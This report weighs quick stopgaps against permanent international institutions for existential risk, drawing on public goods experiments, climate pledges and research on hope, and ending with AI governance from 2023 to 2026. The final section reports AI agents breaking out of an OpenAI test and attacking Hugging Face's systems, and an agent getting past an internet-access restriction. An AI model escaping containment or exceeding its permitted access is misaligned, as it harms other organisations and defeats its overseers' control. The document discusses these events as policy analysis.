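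In an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, players chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Only 37 per cent chose sanctions in the first round, but 93 per cent did in the last. The abstract describes the sanction-free society as becoming "fully depopulated". By the final round, members of the community with sanctions gave 19 of their 20 tokens on average, while the few players still outside it gave three.

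In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The table shows how popular sanctions were and how many more tokens per round players earned with them than without.

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Extra earnings before round 5 | Extra earnings after round 5 |
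|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2006 | 37% | 93% | −5.9 | +5.8 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | −7.8 | +2.7 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | −3.4 | +5.1 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | −6.7 | +3.0 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | −4.8 | +5.0 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | −6.7 | +2.3 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | −7.3 | +3.1 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | −4.5 | +7.2 |

Five laboratories met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. Oxford and Warsaw did not, because players there did not earn clearly more with sanctions in the last round, and too few players in Oxford had chosen sanctions. More than half of the players in every new laboratory chose sanctions from the start, so the initial reluctance did not reappear.

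The early losses appeared in every laboratory. On these averages, someone who joined the community with sanctions at the start of the original experiment would have recovered the early losses by about round 10. In Bologna, this would have taken until about round 17. In Valencia, sanctions brought no clear gain until after round 10, and recovering the losses would have taken until about round 22 of 30. These figures are rough, because players moved between the communities and the later averages include the best rounds. Still, in most of these laboratories, a ten-round game would have ended before the gains from sanctions made up for the early losses.

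These results give some support to critics who say institutions are too slow. Even an institution that exists from the first day can leave its members worse off for a while, and the games leave out the time it takes to set one up. But the early losses came mostly from punishing people who had not yet learned to cooperate. A new body that began with light penalties, or spent its first years on inspection and advice, might avoid some of these losses, though it might also take longer to change anyone's behaviour.

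### Whether players will set up a sanctioning body

Gürerk and colleagues let their players join a ready-made community with sanctions. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) had players found the institution themselves. At the University of Amsterdam, groups of four played 20 rounds, and each player received 20 points per round. Players first said whether they were willing to join an organisation. The volunteers then learned how many others were willing and voted on whether to go ahead. If they all agreed, the organisation put every member's full 20 points into the common pool and split a cost of two points among its members. Players who stayed out could contribute as little as they liked.

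The game had two versions, with returns of 0.4 and 0.65 points to each player for every point in the pool. In the version with the lower return, an organisation of three would still benefit its members, who would each earn about 23.3 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. But the fourth player could stay out, contribute nothing and earn 44. If all four joined, each would earn 31.5.

The players cared a great deal about this unfairness. When exactly three volunteered in that version, they founded the organisation only 23 per cent of the time, although refusing usually cost them money. When all four volunteered, they founded it 69 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent in the last five rounds. Overall, groups had an organisation in 43 per cent of rounds with the lower return and 61 per cent with the higher one.

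Being able to found an organisation helped groups despite the many failures. With the lower return, average contributions rose from 5.0 points to 10.6, and groups obtained 51 per cent of the possible gains instead of 25 per cent. With the higher return, contributions rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Players were already cooperating fairly well in that version, so an institution had less room to improve the result.

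These results suggest that a few willing governments may struggle to start without the rest, because some might refuse an arrangement that would benefit them if a rival would benefit more by staying out. This doesn't always happen, since CEPI began with a few willing donors. Its founders chose how much to give, whereas members of Kosfeld's organisation had to give everything, so a small coalition may be easier to form if it requires less from its members.

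The experiment also offers some evidence on whether hope for a future institution displaces action now. With the higher return, players whose group had failed to found an organisation gave an average of 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for players who never had the option. This suggests that a failed attempt might make people less willing to help voluntarily. The evidence is weak, because the difference was only marginally significant and did not appear clearly with the lower return. Failed attempts were also probably more common in groups with uncooperative members, who would have given little anyway.

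Who decides the penalties can matter too. Ordinary players sometimes punish people who contributed generously, perhaps out of spite or revenge. In a working paper that the economist Ernst Fehr co-wrote, such punishment almost disappeared when judges decided the penalties. That favours an institution with independent officials over a system in which governments penalise one another, provided governments will accept the officials' rulings.

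### How far the games apply to governments

Players in these games risk only small sums. In Amsterdam they earned €23.90 on average for about two hours, and many would take risks with that amount that they would never take with their lives. Fear of a real catastrophe might make people cooperate more, but it could also make them less trusting, as it did in the disputes over nuclear inspection.

Most of the players were students or other volunteers at European laboratories. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in places with different cultural traditions. Hauser and colleagues tried to connect their game to countries and found that, among 128 of them, the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies. However, democracy may not be the cause, and a policy within one country is little evidence of whether countries will accept majority votes among themselves.

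Governments negotiate through representatives who can lose office. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, tried to reproduce this in the laboratory. Eighteen players formed six "countries" of three. Each country had a representative who decided how much to pay towards preventing a shared loss, and the other members could re-elect or replace that representative. Players tended to choose representatives who practised extortion, giving less than a fair share while pressing the other countries to make up the difference. This design is closer to real diplomacy than a game between individuals, but each country was still only three students sharing a few euros, without a state's army, secret weapons programme or veto.

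The rules in these games also work far better than real ones. In Hauser's game nobody could reject the vote, and in Kosfeld's the computer collected the members' contributions. Players in the punishment games saw what everyone had given. When players see unreliable reports of contributions, punishment can lower earnings even over a long game. Unreliable information was also one of the main obstacles to nuclear agreements. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of what a binding rule could achieve once states have accepted it than of how to get states to accept it.

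None of these experiments makes players choose between spending money to prevent a loss now and spending it to build a rule for later, which is the choice that divides Ord's critics and defenders. A game could test this cheaply by giving groups a collective-risk target to reach and letting them also pay towards a rule that would take effect several rounds later. Unlike humanity, though, groups that failed could try again. Kosfeld's players needed several rounds to become good at founding organisations. In the first round of the version with the lower return, players who could found one gave 9.8 points on average, while players who couldn't gave 12.4.

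## Whether hope and distant pledges prompt action or replace it

Third, critics claim that people do less about present dangers because they expect a future institution to deal with them. Researchers have hardly tested this on proposals like Ord's. The closest evidence comes from climate change, where governments have been promising future action for more than thirty years and psychologists have studied how hope affects what people do now.

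The Swedish activist Greta Thunberg made a version of the complaint famous. At Davos in January 2019 she told world leaders that she did not want their hope and that she wanted them to panic, then act. In a talk two months earlier, she had said that people should look for action first and hope would follow. James Dawes recalls in *The future of human rights* that she dismissed the 2021 Glasgow climate summit as "blah, blah, blah" before it had begun. Dawes, a delegate there, describes how optimism at the summit collapsed when India and China forced the others to weaken a pledge to phase out coal.

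### The argument against hope

The writer Pamela Swanigan goes further than Thunberg. In *It's Time To Give Up Hope For A Better Climate* (2024), she argues that hopeful environmentalists play down how much damage is already unavoidable, so their message clashes with what people read in the news. She thinks this pushes some people into denial and leaves others struggling with the contradiction, and that neither group acts. She quotes James Stockdale, an American admiral held as a prisoner of war in North Vietnam. He thought the optimistic prisoners were the ones who died, because they kept expecting to be free by Christmas, then by Easter, and each date passed.

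Swanigan's criticism of "the long hope" is the part of her argument closest to the dispute over Ord's institution. The phrase comes from John Collier, an American official who hoped in the 1940s that Western societies would learn a reverence for nature from Native Americans. Swanigan objects that such a change would take almost unlimited time, while the emergencies need action now. She proposes instead J. R. R. Tolkien's idea of the long defeat, a battle that people keep fighting although they cannot finally win it. She points out that soldiers have gone into battle without hope, and that people don't abandon a dying relative.

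Swanigan's examples show that people can act without expecting victory, but not that they act without expecting to achieve anything. Someone who sits with a dying parent can still be a comfort, and Swanigan leaves room for small victories. Thorstad's constant-risk model also describes a long defeat, because humanity is certain to die out eventually, yet reducing the risk still has value in the model. At least one of the past hopes Swanigan criticizes also turned out well. Among the misleading appeals she attributes to older activists is the advice not to give up on the ozone layer, which is now recovering.

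The writers Swanigan criticises define hope differently. The primatologist Jane Goodall says real hope requires action, and the essayist Rebecca Solnit says it means recognising that people are partly deciding the future now. Swanigan answers that they have changed the meaning of the word, because hope ordinarily means wanting something and expecting to get it. She may be right about ordinary usage, but they also rely on the claim that people act only if they think success is possible.

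That claim is plausible but incomplete. People who are sure that nothing will help, or that all will be well, have no practical reason to make sacrifices. On this reasoning, people should be most willing to act when they think their own effort might affect the outcome. A distant institution could strengthen or weaken this belief, depending on what people think the institution still needs from them.

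### What surveys and experiments found

Surveys suggest that the reason for someone's hope matters more than how much of it they have. In a 2012 study, the psychologist Maria Ojala questioned 723 teenagers and 381 young adults in Sweden. She distinguished constructive hope, which rests on what people can do about climate change, from hope that rests on denying or playing down the problem. Those with more constructive hope reported more environmentally friendly behaviour, while those whose hope rested on denial reported less. According to Swanigan, Ojala's 2023 review of the research found the same pattern in a few studies but contradictory or inconclusive results overall, because researchers defined hope in different ways.

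Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019) found something similar among Americans, in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*. People who were hopeful because they thought humanity was rising to the challenge were more likely to support climate policies and to be willing to take political action, while those who expected God or nature to take care of the problem were less likely to. Some kinds of doubt, such as the worry that too few other people cared, also went with engagement. A meta-analysis by Nathaniel Geiger and colleagues (2023), *Hopium or empowering hope?*, also found that hope and engagement tended to go together, though not for every kind of hope.

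Hope for a future institution could belong to either group. Ojala counts trust in scientists, campaigners and politicians as a source of constructive hope, so someone who expects governments to found a good institution might be more active now. But someone who expects it to be founded without their help is closer to the Americans who left the matter to God or nature.

All of these are correlations. If Thunberg is right that action produces hope, active people would be more hopeful even if hope never led anyone to act. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers give people different messages and compare what they do.

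In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding compared an optimistic message about progress in curbing carbon emissions with a pessimistic one. The optimistic message made readers feel less at risk and less distressed, and it did less to motivate them to help reduce emissions. It also did not make them feel more able to do something about the problem, the benefit that defenders of hopeful messages would expect. This is some evidence of complacency, but the readers learned of progress that had already happened, which may affect people differently from a proposal that still needs their support.

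Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The effects were small, varied by outcome, and were mostly limited to people who were not sceptical about climate change. Making climate change feel closer to home strengthened belief in it the most, by 2.3 per cent. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6 per cent. Gloomy information raised willingness to share a climate message on social media by 12.1 per cent.

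For the last outcome, which required effort, participants could work through pages of a tedious task with numbers, and the organisers planted trees in return. None of the 11 interventions led people to do more of this work, and several led them to do less, including the gloomy information that had worked so well on social media. So a message can lead people to do less about a danger even when it gets them to talk about it more. This is a problem for Gardiner's hope that institutions can draw on people's concern for their successors, because the letter to a future generation increased support for policies but did not lead people to do more of the task.

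None of those messages included a claim that somebody would solve the problem later, which is the situation the critics have in mind. A 2016 experiment by Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz, with more than 650 participants, came closer. They told some participants that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might partly offset climate change, then measured how much participants were willing to do to reduce emissions at their own expense. People who had heard about the technology did more than people who had not. Perhaps it alarmed them or made the problem seem more serious. A reassuring proposal for an international body might not have that effect, but the experiment shows that a possible future remedy does not always weaken present effort.

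In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found displacement in the opposite direction. They ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in making policy. Fewer people supported a carbon tax when they were also offered a cheap measure that enrolled households in green electricity by default, though the tax would have cut emissions far more. The researchers attribute this to false hope that the problem can be solved without much cost. The effect disappeared when they told participants how little the cheap measure would achieve.

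That result should worry defenders of stopgaps at least as much as defenders of institutions, because the easy, immediate measure reduced support for the more ambitious one. Being honest about the size of the stopgap's effect was enough to fix this. However, participants only stated their support, and the tree-planting results suggest that stated support is a poor guide to what people will do when acting requires a sacrifice.

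### Promises as an excuse for delay

How governments use promises may matter more than how individuals behave in experiments. A minister can use a distant promise to put off an unpopular decision even if the promise gives nobody hope.

In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson (2020) trace this through the history of climate policy. Since the Rio summit of 1992, governments have framed their aims first as stable emissions, then as percentage cuts, concentrations of greenhouse gases, total carbon budgets and limits on temperature. The technologies meant to achieve these aims changed too, from efficiency and nuclear power to capturing carbon dioxide at power stations and, more recently, removing it from the air. When a technology failed to arrive on the expected scale, a new promise replaced it. McLaren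 and Markusson argue that each new promise made the task look manageable without drastic cuts, so governments could delay again.

The history fits the critics' claim well, but reliance on distant remedies may also be partly a result of delay. When governments delay, modellers have to assume more future technology to keep the same target reachable on paper. Delay and reliance probably each contribute to the other. Nobody can say how much more governments would have done if the models had included no such technologies.

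In *Discourses of climate delay*, William Lamb and colleagues (2020) describe twelve arguments that people use to justify doing too little about climate change while accepting that it is real. One is technological optimism, the belief that future inventions will make hard choices unnecessary. Another, which they call "all talk, little action", is to cite ambitious targets or recent progress as if these were enough. A government could easily make similar arguments about a promised global institution.

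The list by Lamb and colleagues also includes arguments that critics of institutions sometimes use, such as that the necessary change is politically impossible or that it is already too late. Defenders of institutions risk a different one, policy perfectionism, which means holding out for a flawless measure that everybody supports. But an argument used as an excuse can still be correct. The Baruch Plan was impossible in 1946, even though that suited people who wanted to keep building bombs. Lamb and colleagues classify the arguments but do not measure how much delay each one causes.

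### What the Paris pledges achieved

The 2015 Paris Agreement makes it possible to compare promises with results. Each government chooses its own emissions target and is supposed to submit a new one every five years. Many have also set a date, often around mid-century, for reaching net zero, when they would remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) reports each year on the emissions gap, the difference between the emissions cuts governments have pledged and the cuts needed to meet the agreement's temperature goals.

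The latest report came out on 21 October 2026. Its main finding, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), is that a temporary breach of the 1.5°C limit is now inevitable. The table compares pledges with the cuts UNEP thinks are needed, all relative to 2025 emissions. The figures come from Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces parts of UNEP's summary.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
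|---|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, if governments keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% | Not given |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% | 37% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% | 69% |

Governments have pledged between a quarter and a third of the cuts needed by 2035 to return warming to 1.5°C. Even if they made all the needed cuts, UNEP gives only about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C, after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century. Swanigan claims that things would keep getting worse even if everybody did what was necessary. This is right about the next few decades but may be wrong about the end of the century.

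The longer-term promises make the outlook seem much better. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP expects warming of up to 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if governments also keep their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. More than two thirds of that improvement depends on the net-zero targets, which are the most distant and the ones governments have prepared for least. Japan Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"* notes that seven members of the G20 group of large economies were likely to meet their 2030 targets with existing policies and nine were off track or uncertain, while few were clearly on course for net zero.

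UNEP's own conclusion is close to the critics' complaint. *UN Sounds Climate Alarm, Calls For 18% Cut In Global Carbon Emissions* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports UNEP's finding that governments were failing to turn long-term commitments into effective short-term measures. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, said "We procrastinated" about the years when 1.5°C was still within reach.

The new path back to 1.5°C also shows the pattern that McLaren and Markusson describe. It requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, roughly eight years of global emissions at the 2024 level, and UNEP is unsure whether removal on this scale is possible. Delay has made the target more dependent on this technology. It has also made steeper cuts necessary. Emissions would now have to fall by 5.7 per cent a year until 2035, compared with 5.0 per cent a year under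 the earlier plan, which assumed that cuts began in 2019.

But there is also evidence that distant pledges prompt action. UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025) reports that projected warming was 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement and is now 2.8°C under current policies. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP says the agreement has played a key role in lowering the projections and in encouraging renewable energy, policies and targets.

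Since the agreement, the world's renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected, and solar power seven times as fast, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). Solar and wind power avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025, according to Xinhua's *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026). Total greenhouse gas emissions that year were 58.4 billion tonnes, so they would have been about 7 per cent higher without solar and wind power.

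It is hard to tell how much credit to give the pledges. Solar panels were becoming cheaper before 2015, largely because Germany and others subsidised them and Chinese factories learned to make them in huge numbers. The Paris Agreement may have sped this up by making investors more confident that demand would last. But cheap solar power may also have made governments willing to pledge more, and we can't observe what would have happened without the agreement.

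The evidence is better for policies already in force. UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies. EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026) reports that electricity policies cut emissions by an average of 9 per cent compared with having no such policy, and that carbon taxes and similar economic measures cut them by 5–13 per cent. UNEP warns that these results come from particular countries and periods and may not apply everywhere.

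UNEP also looked at 69 large falls in emissions across countries and industries between 2000 and 2020. Xinhua reports that 63 of them came within two years of a new or stronger policy. The count includes only large falls, so it does not show how often policies work. It appears to come from a 2024 study led by Annika Stechemesser, which examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries, so most policies were not followed by a large fall. Still, the successes show that governments can reduce emissions quickly by putting measures into effect before a more complete international system exists.

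Pledges seem to help when they lead to such measures, but they have not led to enough of them. Governments promised more and also did more, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the critics' claim, that promises replace action altogether. The record is consistent with a weaker version, that distant targets let governments do less than they otherwise would have done. Emissions data cannot settle whether this happened, because they do not show what governments would have done without the targets.

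A government can also withdraw a pledge. The outlook in the 2026 report is worse than the previous year's, partly because the United States left the Paris Agreement and partly because researchers revised their estimates of past emissions upwards, as UNEP's Anne Olhoff explains in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Yet the gap between pledges and policies appeared to narrow, mainly because UNEP no longer counted the American pledge, Mail & Guardian reports.

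The old dispute about hope has reappeared among people who agree on the science. In September 2026, UNEP published a separate report on what happens when warming exceeds 1.5°C. In a statement titled *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), the research group Climate Analytics complained that the report contained too little about solutions, such as phasing out fossil fuels. Andersen also insists that it is not time to give up. Both sides have reason for caution, because good news made people complacent in one of the experiments and bad news made them work less in another.

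### From emissions targets to new institutions

A government that promises to reach net zero by 2050 can point to that promise when voters ask what it is doing about climate change. Ord's proposal for a general institution for existential risk is still only an essay. No government has promised to found such an institution, so no minister can plausibly use it as an excuse at present. The critics' claim would be stronger if governments endorsed the proposal, set a distant date and began to negotiate.

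Past negotiations suggest that governments can work toward a distant agreement and still act sooner. They adopted a moratorium on nuclear testing during the slow talks on a test ban, and they amended the International Health Regulations during the slow talks on the pandemic agreement. They adopted no stopgap while negotiating the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but rivalry explains this better than hope does, since neither superpower was relying on the plan.

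Dawes argues that working through existing human rights institutions and imagining entirely new ones belong together. He compares the first to handing out cloth masks during the pandemic, which was never going to end the crisis but saved lives, and the second to dreaming of a vaccine. The comparison leaves out competition for money and attention, which was slight between masks and vaccines but could be serious between two diplomatic projects. It also overstates the prospects of new institutions, because scientists had good reasons to expect a vaccine and nobody has comparable reasons to expect Ord's institution.

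Drawing on the political scientist Kathryn Sikkink and the philosopher William James, Dawes also suggests that people make human rights institutions more effective by choosing to believe in them, and that he undermined them when he despaired in Glasgow. This is plausible for a body that depends on voluntary cooperation, since governments are more likely to obey rules they expect others to obey. The claim applies much less to a body that does not exist, and belief alone did not save the coal pledge.

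Campaigners want the International Criminal Court to be able to prosecute ecocide, the severe and wanton destruction of the environment. Dawes predicted that climate efforts would benefit immediately and significantly as soon as somebody formally proposed this, because oil executives would start to fear prosecution. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa made the proposal in September 2024, which allows a rough test of his prediction. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose slightly in the following year. Global totals are too crude to reveal a small effect, but they show no sign of the large, immediate one Dawes expected. So a proposal for a new legal power probably does little by itself, even when a court already exists to use it.

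Another advantage of emissions targets over proposals for institutions is that the targets are numbers with dates, so UNEP can publish the shortfall every year and everyone can see which governments are behind. By the end of September 2025, only 60 parties to the agreement had submitted their new pledges, according to UN News. By the 2026 report, around two thirds of countries had done so, though the pledges were still inadequate despite the publicity. A government that says it supports an institution for existential risk can let decades pass without missing any target, unless it has also named steps it will take by certain dates.

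Supporters of a new institution could easily copy this part of the Paris Agreement. They could ask each government what it will do about nuclear, biological and other dangers before the institution opens, and publish the results every year. Governments have prepared better for their 2030 climate targets than for their mid-century ones, which suggests that the deadlines for these pledges should be near.

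The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, whom Swanigan cites, describes a dilemma that would remain even with good milestones. The actions that would be enough to avert catastrophe are not feasible, and the feasible ones are not enough. Ord's critics tend to emphasise the first problem and his defenders the second. In climate policy the dilemma has eased a little, because cheap solar power made some sufficient actions feasible. Governments helped bring this about through subsidies that would have looked far too small compared with the whole problem.

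## Artificial intelligence: quick measures and proposed institutions, 2023 to 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, the attack went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reported other incidents since. None of these incidents came close to an existential catastrophe, but they prompted a rush of pauses, pledges, bills and summits. Proposals for permanent institutions to govern AI were already several years old by then. Governments and companies are therefore trying stopgaps and institutions against the same danger at the same time, though neither has had long to work.

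Some people who build AI think there is little time. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI developers believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. These are personal judgements that are not based on a record of past cases, but if correct they would change the comparison between stopgaps and institutions. Ord's figure for AI is also about 10 per cent, but spread over the century. If all of that risk fell in the next ten years, the decade would contain about 62 per cent of his total risk for the century. A stopgap that halved the risk for ten years would then do about twice as much good as an institution that halved it from year 30, even if governments were certain to build the institution. The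 stopgap would have to be much stronger than any that companies or governments have tried so far.

### A technology that outpaces its rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities advance quickly, but evidence about their risks and about which safeguards work emerges slowly. Policymakers may adopt useless measures if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

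The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, gives one example of harm from restricting a technology and one of harm from leaving it unregulated. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after religious lobbyists won a moratorium in 2001, and governments now struggle with the harms of social media after leaving it alone for two decades. Temporary measures have one advantage in this dilemma, because a mistaken one lapses, while a permanent institution may preserve the mistake.

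The research group METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is 3.5 minutes. By May 2026 METR could say only that the leading system managed at least 16 hours, because its tests did not measure longer tasks reliably. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimate that this length has recently doubled about every four months.

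The United Nations took 22 months to go from promising a global dialogue on AI to holding one. If the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubled every four months, it would have grown about 45-fold in that time. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so the figure doesn't measure danger, and the trend may not last. Still, a treaty that named particular systems or capabilities would probably be out of date before it entered into force. Governments would do better to agree on procedures for revising the treaty's limits, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did.

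### The institutions on offer

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues described four kinds of institution, which later proposals often resemble. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on about advanced systems and their risks, much as the IPCC does for climate change. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring governments and companies together to give more countries access to the technology. An AI Safety Project would give researchers the computing power and access to models that they need to make AI safer. Governments have since created something like the commission, but not the governance organisation, which is the one that would constrain companies and states.

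More drastic proposals would halt the development of superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train any AI system, forbid some kinds of research, and track AI chips to check compliance. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but admit that the political will does not exist and that technical progress could make the agreement less effective.

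In the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, makes the same point about progress. Building the most advanced AI now takes a huge industrial effort, so governments can see it and intervene. He expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years. In the risk model, delay only removes the protection an institution would have given in the years before it opens. If Miotti is right, a late institution also cuts the risk by a smaller share once it opens, so delay does more harm than the model implies.

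Others doubt that nuclear-style inspection suits AI. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that states developed nuclear weapons at identifiable sites, with tests that others could verify, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. It proposes financial regulation as a better model, because banks also compete across borders and can spread risks that no single institution can contain. The article underrates how few companies and data centres now matter at the frontier. Its argument will become stronger if frontier AI comes to need less computing power, as Miotti expects.

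Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to both the aim and the means of a ban. An open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be safe. Ball thinks somebody would have to build the technology to establish that it can be safe, and that the likely result is a global body with a monopoly on it. The Marketing AI Institute quotes him as calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Like other critics of central bodies, he worries that a single failure or abuse would affect everyone. But supporters of a prohibition need not accept his reasoning, because researchers could study control on weaker systems, and the ban could stay if they never reached agreement.

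A less drastic plan came from a programme of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) led a group drawn largely from Chinese companies, universities and public bodies. The group's paper, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, recommends a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. The platform would coordinate the UN agencies that already deal with AI, set standards and have some power of oversight. Technical experts would handle routine risks, and senior political leaders would handle the gravest. International conventions might gradually add binding duties.

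Starting from existing UN offices would save time, and governments set up several of the group's models relatively quickly, including the convention on reporting nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl. An equivalent duty to report AI incidents would be useful long before any inspectorate existed. But the group also criticises export controls and small, exclusive groupings of countries, so the American government would probably see the plan as serving China. The group's table of recommendations lists mechanisms and expected outcomes but no deadlines.

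Finland, Norway and some twenty other countries also propose an international body to oversee the most advanced systems, along with common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, and independent evaluations, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises a narrower proposal by the legal scholar Jon Truby for a UN-backed emergency plan. The plan would set out warning signs, triggers for declaring a crisis, ways to shut systems down, and a single authorised channel for communication. Governments could write it without founding an agency, though agreeing on who may order a shutdown would be hard.

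The IPS Journal article, by a former senior official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argues that institutions can be built quickly. Governments quickly founded the International Energy Agency after the oil shock of the 1970s, and they set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. In the author's experience, governments moved fast in a crisis because they focused on what a new body had to do instead of waiting for a perfect design.

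The examples show that a capable body can start within about a year. But the energy agency's founders were oil importers with a common interest, and they didn't need the exporters to join. An AI agency would need both the United States and China to join. The article also mentions the 15 per cent minimum tax on large companies. Countries agreed to it through the OECD in 2021, but it unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States.

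### What companies and governments have done

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier tests and training for several weeks. After an OpenAI agent got past a restriction on its internet access in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause and said it would resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards. No government could have acted as fast, but the companies decided for themselves when to stop and when it was safe to resume.

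From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. Semafor reported that Anthropic removed this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is understandable, because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a pledge that lapses when rivals are close is a weak safeguard, because that is when the pressure to continue is greatest.

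On 29 September, less than three months after the attack, President Trump and six companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. On 3 December officials and the companies set some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. By then each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

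These are specific tasks with near deadlines, which many climate pledges lack. But a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and the companies hire their own auditors. Hoffman and colleagues pooled studies of treaties and found that oversight without penalties made no detectable difference. Two weeks before the signing, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had said that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

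The American and Chinese governments also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. According to the researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, this matters because it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The hotline of 1963 reduced a similar danger. By November 2026 the new channel still lacked basic details. The investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end.

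When Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, they agreed, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Leaders can reach an unwritten understanding quickly, but either government can later deny what it covered.

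The UN's scientific panel and dialogue both go back to the Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted in September 2024 at the same summit as the Pact for the Future. Chesterman writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" at that summit for anything ambitious. Yet the panel now exists, and governments, companies and campaigners met in Geneva in July 2026 for the two-day dialogue (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). The UN has not managed to appoint its envoy for future generations, but it can evidently create a weak body within two years when enough governments want one.

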